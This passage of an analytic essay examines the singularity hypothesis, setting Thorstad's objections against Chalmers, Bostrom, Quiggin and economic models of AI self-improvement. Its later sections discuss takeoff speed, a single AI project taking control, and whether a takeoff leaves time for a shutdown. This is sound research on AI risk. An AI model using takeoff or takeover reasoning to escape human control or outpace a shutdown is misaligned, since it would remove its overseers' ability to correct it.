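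Growth of this kind tends to stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the projection Thorstad uses levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This is a fair account of Bostrom, but Chalmers claims less. He allows decades for the step from AI+ to superintelligence, and a hundredfold rise over 30 years requires only about 17 per cent growth a year. Doubts about whether growth can continue for 30 years affect his claim, but doubts about curves that reach infinity don't.

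One reader of *Summary* (Kruus, 2024), a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the growth has to last long, since a few days might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader thought the break would come when people stopped being the most intelligent agents in the world, whatever happened to growth afterwards. In Chalmers's terms, the reader was concerned with reaching AI+, while Thorstad was asking about AI++.

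### Who has to prove it

Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for it. That starting probability strongly affects what someone should conclude from the evidence. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if there will be a singularity as if there won't. A person who started at 1 per cent should move to about 9 per cent, and a person who started at 20 per cent should move to about 71 per cent.

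People choose different starting points partly because they read economic history differently. Another of Kruus's readers cited work by David Roodman (2020) suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. If so, expecting the pattern to roughly continue is hardly extraordinary, and a large rise in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of it.

Thorstad addressed a similar point in the comments on a second summary, by Harris. He argued that growth has historically moved from slower to faster kinds, none of which was itself accelerating, and that the fastest sustained growth observed is exponential. He also said his paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. A reader saw little difference, because economists generally think technology is the main cause of long-run growth.

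A series of moves to faster growth looks like acceleration over a long enough period, so Thorstad's critics have a reasonable argument about the past. But von Foerster's curve also fitted the past, so a good fit doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. The economic record is also only indirect evidence about superintelligence, because an economy can grow much faster without any single machine being far more intelligent than a person.

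### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. The remaining fish are deeper and more cautious, so each catch takes longer.

He gives figures from several fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

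Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in semiconductors, meaning progress per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued because the industry kept adding people and money.

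Thorstad accepts that machines would cope better than people with one cause of the decline in research productivity, which is that researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute anything new. But he thinks the main cause is that the easier problems have already been solved, which would hold back machines too. Small losses also compound. If each round of self-improvement makes research 5 per cent less productive, then after 50 rounds the same effort yields only about 8 per cent of what it did at the start.

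The best reply is that machines could add researchers much faster than ideas get harder to find. The chip figures themselves show how this might work. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, and it took 18 times the research effort. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, the industry could have increased its research staff eighteen-fold with a tiny fraction of the new computing power. (This leaves out the factories, materials and test runs that chip research also needs, and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily run twice as many researchers.)

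One of Harris's readers cited economic theory by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who showed in 2023 that hyperbolic growth can occur even with strongly diminishing returns to innovation. The reader named two conditions for this: AI can do most economically useful tasks, and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them on paper by assuming enough growth elsewhere, but he wants to know why we should make that assumption.

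### A faster method and a proven limit

Matrix multiplication is a good test of the fishing argument. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to use seven block products instead of eight. Applying the same method to the blocks, and then to their blocks, reduces the work to about n^2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω.

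Progress then slowed. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall described the numerical gains since 1987 as "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". The last two record exponents before AI became involved were 2.371339 and 2.371177. Nobody could rule out an exponent of 2, which is the minimum because each matrix has n² entries. Alman and Li (2026) noted that researchers often conjectured that the answer was 2.

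In late September 2026, OpenAI's AI brought the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.258, and on 2 October it reached 9/4, or 2.25. The total drop was about 750 times as large as the difference between the previous two records. By the end of October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had reached the same bound with an explicit algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4.

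Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof is by contradiction. Anyone with a method that beat 9/4 could use it to compress certain networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed two separate proof checkers.

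| Method or limit | Exponent | Doubling n multiplies the work by |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 |
| Best before the AI results | 2.371 | 5.17 |
| OpenAI's method, and the proven limit | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| The value many researchers expected | 2 | 4 |

The October result is evidence against Thorstad's view that new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. Almost 40 years of tiny gains had made the problem look nearly exhausted, and then a new kind of researcher made a large one. The November result supports another of his suggestions, that some algorithms may already be close to the best achievable performance. No researcher, however intelligent, can now improve this exponent further.

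None of this makes everyday computing faster. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices, and Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because the constants the exponent leaves out are enormous. The limit also leaves room for practical improvements. OpenAI's proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is half a billion, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion. Engineers might also design AI systems that need fewer matrix multiplications. And this is one problem, which people noticed because AI did so well on it, so we can't infer from it how often such jumps will happen.

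### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third reason is that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times as fast, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. Mining materials, building chip factories and generating power can hold back progress in the same way. We may well speed these up, but he finds it implausible that they will all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

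In a comment on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post by the Australian economist John Quiggin, Robb Lutton gave an example from his company, which had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years. Processors were doubling in speed about every two years, but his customers' work was getting twice as fast only about once a decade, because memory and disks had improved much more slowly. Better software had helped more than better hardware.

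Harris's readers replied first that the things AI progress depends on can partly replace each other. If data run short, engineers can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. This is a good reply where substitutes exist, but nothing replaces a chip factory quickly. Their second reply was that the argument proves too much, since bottlenecks didn't stop programs from surpassing people at chess and Go. But Thorstad is arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude, and those programs only had to surpass the best human players.

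His fourth reason is that physical limits eventually slow any such process. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. One of Kruus's readers objected that energy costs have not risen faster than computation. Thorstad answered that we will still need a lot of energy to reach superintelligence.

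Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended. The limits are real, but earlier forecasts placed them too close. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin reported that typical chips had hundreds of millions of transistors and that the industry had plans for perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power. By 2022 the best chips had 114 billion transistors, several hundred times as many.

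### Exponential inputs, linear results

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

Thorstad makes the same point with Moore's law. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years. He thinks many readers will find this implausible, and that anyone who accepts it has to explain what "intelligent" means here.

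Whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale, though, as Chalmers pointed out. Chess and Go ratings, for example, use the Elo system, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. So if a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its scoring ratio against a fixed opponent grows tenfold every four years.

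This shows that "linear" has no fixed meaning here, but not that intelligence is growing exponentially in any sense that matters. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that consistently rises exponentially. They can name the scoring ratio, but they would still have to show that a machine with ten times the ratio is ten times as good at designing its successor.

Thorstad also discusses scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as it gets more data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). These are power laws, so each doubling of an input cuts the error by about the same fraction. He says that, on the leading estimates, this improvement falls short of even the proportionality that Chalmers's argument needs.

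### Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with the average person is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then.

He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers. Chalmers could avoid this objection by talking only about design ability, as he does in the version of his argument that replaces intelligence with a capacity G. But then it's no longer clear that the gap between Turing and the average person was small, and Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all.

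Bostrom's argument uses a simple equation:

rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. If optimization power is high and recalcitrance stays low, the result is an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that machine intelligence would be easy to improve. Thorstad finds three plausible but too weak: people could quickly improve the first brain emulation, give a machine much more to read, or run it on better hardware. None of this shows that the gains would continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom mentions the Library of Congress as something a machine could absorb, and Thorstad answers that humanity already has it. The other two reasons are that a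 single clever insight might be enough, and that machines might start improving themselves rapidly once their general reasoning is good enough. Thorstad says these mostly restate the singularity hypothesis.

Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth also requires recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of added intelligence, to fall as intelligence rises. He supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and better software. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so the effort needed per unit halves each time. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteen-fold and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

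Only the second reply has much force. By 2014 the industry was putting in 18 times the effort of 1971, but each year it was adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip. The effort per added transistor had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 100,000, which is close to what Bostrom assumed. But if machine intelligence rose by the same amount each year over that period, each unit of improvement took 18 times as much effort at the end as at the start. The same history therefore supports Bostrom if progress is measured in transistors, and Thorstad if it is measured on a scale where intelligence rose steadily. Bostrom has not shown that his scale is the right one, and because he is predicting an explosion, this gap in the evidence weakens his case more than Thorstad's.

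### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin reached a similar question through economics when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He found only the appeal to Moore's law worth taking seriously. Computing power that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in 20 years. He thought computers might then do mostly what they already did, at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one industry after another, and each would then start to improve at the speed of computing. He thought this had happened in communications around 1990, when technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent.

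The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how strongly purchases respond to a fall in price. If the price halves and people buy exactly twice as much, the elasticity is one and total spending stays the same. If the elasticity stays at 1.5 while the price halves ten times, spending rises 32-fold. At 0.5, it falls to a thirty-second of what it was. Familiar, steady growth requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

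He suggested a reason why the elasticity might really be close to one, though he had not fully worked it out. In weather forecasting, linear improvements take exponential increases in computing, and many other problems may be similar. If performance rises with the logarithm of computing power C, and people also value each unit of performance equally, then an extra unit of computing is worth k/C, where k is a constant. People buy until this equals the price p, so C = k/p. Total spending pC is therefore always k, which means the elasticity is exactly one.

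So if Thorstad is right about linear results, cheaper computing alone won't necessarily transform the economy. But the extra assumption may well fail, because a machine just good enough to replace a researcher could be worth far more than one that is slightly worse. Quiggin also treats progress in computing as external. Brett Bellmore, a commenter on the 2005 post, wrote that the curve wouldn't really spike until AI tools could improve themselves.

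Quiggin (2026) reissued the review on 19 October in *The Singularity has been postponed*, having realized that he had already sketched the analysis people were now looking for. He posted it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) and applied it to the AI boom. If superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics, leave much else unchanged, and lose investors most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but said no one can tell for sure.

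### If the rise is limited

Even if Thorstad is right about superintelligence, machines could still change the world. One of Kruus's readers argued that the total amount of intellectual work AI can do matters most. If AI does orders of magnitude more of it than people do, the effect is large even if no single machine is vastly more intelligent than a person. One of Harris's readers would use "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26 per cent a year. That is a looser sense than an intelligence explosion, and people might remain firmly in control throughout.

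The economics writer Noah Smith also doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he says he grew more sceptical of that framing the more he listened to the arguments.

Thorstad agrees that some arguments for catastrophic risk from AI don't need a singularity, and he commends the people developing them. But he thinks these arguments require more proof. If AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, which makes it harder for one system to take control of everything. A less powerful machine might cause a financial disaster or a weapons misfire, which is far short of destroying humanity. If the danger is far off, today's safety research may not apply to the machines that eventually arrive, and later generations may be better placed to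 do the work.

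## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Whether AI self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can speed up progress by doing more research, but the remaining problems get harder. The growing difficulty is Thorstad's main reason for doubting a singularity. Economists have equations for weighing these effects, and the simplest takes a few steps to build.

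### The simplest model

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do when running it. Suppose machines do all the research and nobody adds any chips. When S doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so research effort is proportional to S.

The growth rate of S then changes for two reasons. Each doubling of effort multiplies it by 2^λ, where λ is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of S also makes the next problems harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, a doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 and divides it by 1.41, which leaves it about 15 per cent higher. In general,

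growth rate of S = aS^k, where k = λ − β

and a sets the starting pace. If k is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is faster than exponential. If k is zero, every doubling takes the same time. If k is below zero, S keeps growing but the doublings take longer and longer. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | k = 0.2 | k = 0 | k = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
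| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 3.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| First twenty doublings together | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and twenty make it about a million times better. The three cases look similar at first, so someone with noisy data might not know for years which one they are in.

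In this model, Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the claim that k is at least zero. Software that is twice as good improves by at least twice as much per month only if this is true.

### What past progress says about k

People still do part of the research, so nobody can watch the full loop and measure k. Economists estimate it from the years when humans did all the work. Software improved at a fairly steady rate over that period while the number of researchers grew. For the rate to stay steady, the extra effort must have just cancelled out the harder problems, so

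λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of S

The ratio λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r, and it is above 1 exactly when k is above zero. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes comparing r with 1 as the conventional way to judge whether the loop explodes.

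By this test it probably does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but the 90 per cent ranges were wide, and two of the three included values below 1.

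In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how quickly progress would accelerate at these values. The averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so k = 0.39 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

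The value of λ is odd because, taken literally, it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, while economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, k falls to 0.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still fast, but the change shows that r determines only whether progress accelerates, while how quickly it accelerates depends on λ and β separately.

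### Why nothing becomes infinite

At k = 0.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years. As with Solomonoff's equations, this infinity means only that the model stops being valid before the 7.7 years are up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what might stop the acceleration before then.

Progress could level off long before software reaches the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design. Training data may also lack information about skills that people never write down.

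The more original part of Ord's argument is about the generation time, which is how long it takes to design a better system, train it and put it to work. If this time has a minimum, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. The fixed building time had the same effect in the speed explosion.

Suppose each trip round the loop doubles S and takes at least three months, about as long as some large training runs take today. At k = 0.2, the first ten doublings take the times shown in the table. The eleventh and every later doubling take exactly three months, so growth becomes exponential again, at sixteenfold a year.

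To reach a true infinity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving it each time is fast enough, as in the speed explosion. But if the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, and the total time keeps rising without limit. Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires both generation times that shrink fast enough and gains that add up without limit, and that doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other.

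He concludes that growth faster than exponential but never infinite is the normal case, although the usual equations hardly allow for it. If some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, its growth is accelerating, but it will never reach infinity even if the pattern continues forever. He finds it plausible that progress will first accelerate as machines replace people in the self-improvement loop, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

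This counts against S becoming literally infinite, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require that. At sixteenfold a year, software becomes about a million times better in five years. The important question is how far S can rise before it levels off, and we can't work that out from the equation.

### A speed-up that does not feed on itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate four ideas that people often confuse when they treat any speed-up from AI as a sign of an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself, as most technologies do. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI alone is enough to make progress speed up, without growth in human labour, computing power or any other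 outside input. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter sense than Chalmers's.

Cunningham and colleagues point out, contrary to I. J. Good, that automating all the research doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find or something else may slow self-improvement.

A speed-up can also be very large without reinforcing itself. Suppose k is −0.2, so progress tends to slow down, but automation makes all research ten times as fast from the first day. The first ten doublings then take two years instead of 20. Without the boost, they would take 5.8 years even at k = 0.2. Each doubling still takes longer than the last, from about five weeks for the first to four months for the tenth, but by then the software is a thousand times better. Ord also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up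 would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, since it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

The one-off boost from automation could be bigger than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI models use about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work, so that equals some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need no more computing power to run than today's. If they replaced 2,000 people, the workforce would grow 10,000-fold. Progress would be 100 times as fast with λ = 0.5, and ten times as fast even with λ = 0.25. But they would also need computing power to test their ideas.

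### When computing power is fixed

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A bakery can buy a mixing machine and employ fewer bakers, so mixing machines and bakers are substitutes. But if the bakery has only one oven, a hundredth baker won't produce any more bread, so bakers and ovens are complements.

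AI research uses both thinking and experiments. These may be substitutes, because clever researchers can choose better experiments or use small ones to predict full-scale results. They may also be complements, because researchers eventually have to test each idea, and the most informative tests use a lot of computing power. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, below 1 they are complements, and at 0 they work only in fixed proportions.

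Under the formula most of these papers use, with both inputs weighted equally and computing power fixed, research effort rises by the following factors.

| Elasticity | 100 times as many researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

If the inputs are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is k above zero, as in the simple model. If they are complements, effort hits a ceiling while the problems keep getting harder, so growth eventually slows. Growth could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, a fixed team of humans could set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that scenario fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

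They tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Computing and researchers are substitutes if a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of computing leads a company to use more than about 10 per cent more of it per employee, and complements if the increase is smaller.

The two models produced opposite results. In the first, which measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current AI models. Those AI models keep getting larger, so the price of such an experiment rose even while the price of computing fell. The elasticity in this case was −0.10. The second model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is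 statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for how much computing power companies used for research, so they took a report that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The fixed ratio is most damaging to the second model, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so a close fit is to be expected.

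The first result is also shakier than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements.

Ho and Whitfill show that a fixed supply of chips can matter a great deal even at an elasticity of exactly 1. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of what they were, which takes them below 1, so the self-improvement loop fades.

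A bottleneck doesn't have to slow progress early, though. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which has nearly the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, notes that at an elasticity of 0.83 unlimited AI researchers would still make progress about 30 times as fast. Someone who believes in complements should therefore say how strong they are, because the ceiling leaves room for a dramatic few years at 0.83 but for very little at 0.5.

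### More researchers or more capable ones

The simple model includes the number of researchers but not how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that machines can do, and efficiency is how much they get done with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

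Tadepalli's estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold. He bases it on the length of task a model can complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60 per cent of the work people still have to do. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, because each year software has become about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff has grown about 2.4 times.

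Both estimates are uncertain, so he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges the evidence allows. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns were above 1. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and he is right, because the model leaves out computing power for experiments. It also leaves out machines with better research judgement than any human, which could make an explosion more likely.

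### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli uses past trends to ask whether the loop could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask how close it already is to doing so, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three numbers: how much software improves with research effort, how much AI's capabilities rise with better software, and how much research effort rises with AI's capabilities. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

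Cunningham and colleagues take the first number to be 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. To keep the loop going without outside help, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, so they put the threshold at about 15 per cent more effort per point.

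There is almost no direct evidence for the third number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even if it is right, the gain is only 9 per cent per point, which would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs.

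That figure is an average, and they expect the benefit per point to be rising. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the benefit would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and came from the same eight points, the benefit would again be 9 per cent. So the calculation is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, and it provides little evidence about the following year.

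Crossing the threshold might also bring only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This is the bottleneck Thorstad describes. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly steps in training, the total cost can at most halve until somebody improves the other step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

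An experiment by METR suggests that AI systems run out of easy improvements. METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap gains at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for much longer.

Self-improvement might also be fast only in a narrow area. AI could become extremely good at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving nearly as much at other work. Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle.

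### The loop through the wider economy

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. But better AI also produces more income, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the software loop, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Their rough figures imply a strength of about 0.56 for the software loop, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.44.

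In one of these loops, AI raises output, companies spend the money on more computing power for training, and the larger models raise output again. This loop doesn't need better algorithms. It can also work inside a single company whose revenue pays for its chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening already.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated the combined loops. With full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, their model produced a mathematical singularity within six years. This result held even when some tasks resisted automation, as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough.

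The economic loops help most with the computing bottleneck, because new chips can run new experiments. But they are slower than the software loop, and their strength is very uncertain. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money, which depends on investors' expectations as well as AI's earnings.

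### What researchers have measured, and how badly

Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. The table lists the main numbers that the models need.

| Quantity | Estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 1.1-fold to 10-fold | Studies disagree about what to count, and data since 2024 are scarce |
| Yearly growth in research staff | About 2-fold to 3-fold | Most figures count all employees |
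| Returns to research effort (r) | Central estimates from 0.8 to 4 | Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1 |
| Elasticity between computing power and researchers | 2.58 or about 0 | Depends on how one counts experiments |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | About 9 per cent | Comes from staff judging their own productivity |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers | None | Companies don't publish it |
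| Effect of better AI on economic output | Almost none | Few studies link the use of AI to output |

Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast software efficiency grows would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether self-improvement explodes in his model, more than knowing all his other inputs combined. According to one of his sources, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help large models much more than small ones account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for improvements that work at any size. If we count only the improvements that work at any size, the return on efficiency drops from 1.07 to about 0.1, and self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips fades quickly.

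That may be too pessimistic. Companies were building ever larger models during those years, so they had good reason to look for improvements that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that human or AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for and find other kinds.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises another doubt by suggesting that most software progress may come from better data. If so, the loop's future depends on whether AI can produce good data for itself. In mathematics and programming it partly can, because a model can attempt a problem and a computer can check the answer. In biology it may have to wait for laboratory results.

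Other errors may make estimates of r too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training, leaving out later training and better tools.

The choice of scale is a problem here too, though Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity doesn't depend on using a measure or its logarithm. He also warns against relying on METR's task lengths, because a system that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's test would have an infinite score but might still be bad at learning new skills.

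Even perfect measurements of the present wouldn't settle the matter, because k can change. Ord thinks an r above 1 today is only some evidence for an explosion, and that generation times deserve as much attention. Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to randomly give research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

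## Sudden or gradual: how fast the change could come

Even if machines can improve themselves, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence might take a week or half a century. How long it takes is called the speed of takeoff. Whether people have time to react depends on what they have to do. A parliament might need two years to pass a law, while an engineer might need a minute to switch off a machine, so a takeoff can be too fast for legislation but still leave time for a shutdown.

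Arguments about speed often mix in questions about concentration, or whether a single project gets far ahead of all the others, and warning, or how much people see of weaker but impressive machines before takeoff begins. These questions are separate from speed, because even a short takeoff could involve thousands of companies, and a long one could start when nobody expects it.

Speed affects concentration because it determines how much advantage a lead gives. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its closest rival. If abilities double once a year (on some agreed scale), the leader is 19 per cent better. If they double every week, it is about 8,000 times better.

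A fast takeoff can also happen without a sudden jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Progress in this forecast is continuous, but still fast enough to be dangerous.

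### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on a blog about whether one AI could suddenly take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts. By Hanson's account, both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history would matter as much. But Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. They debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm (Dai and Crowley).

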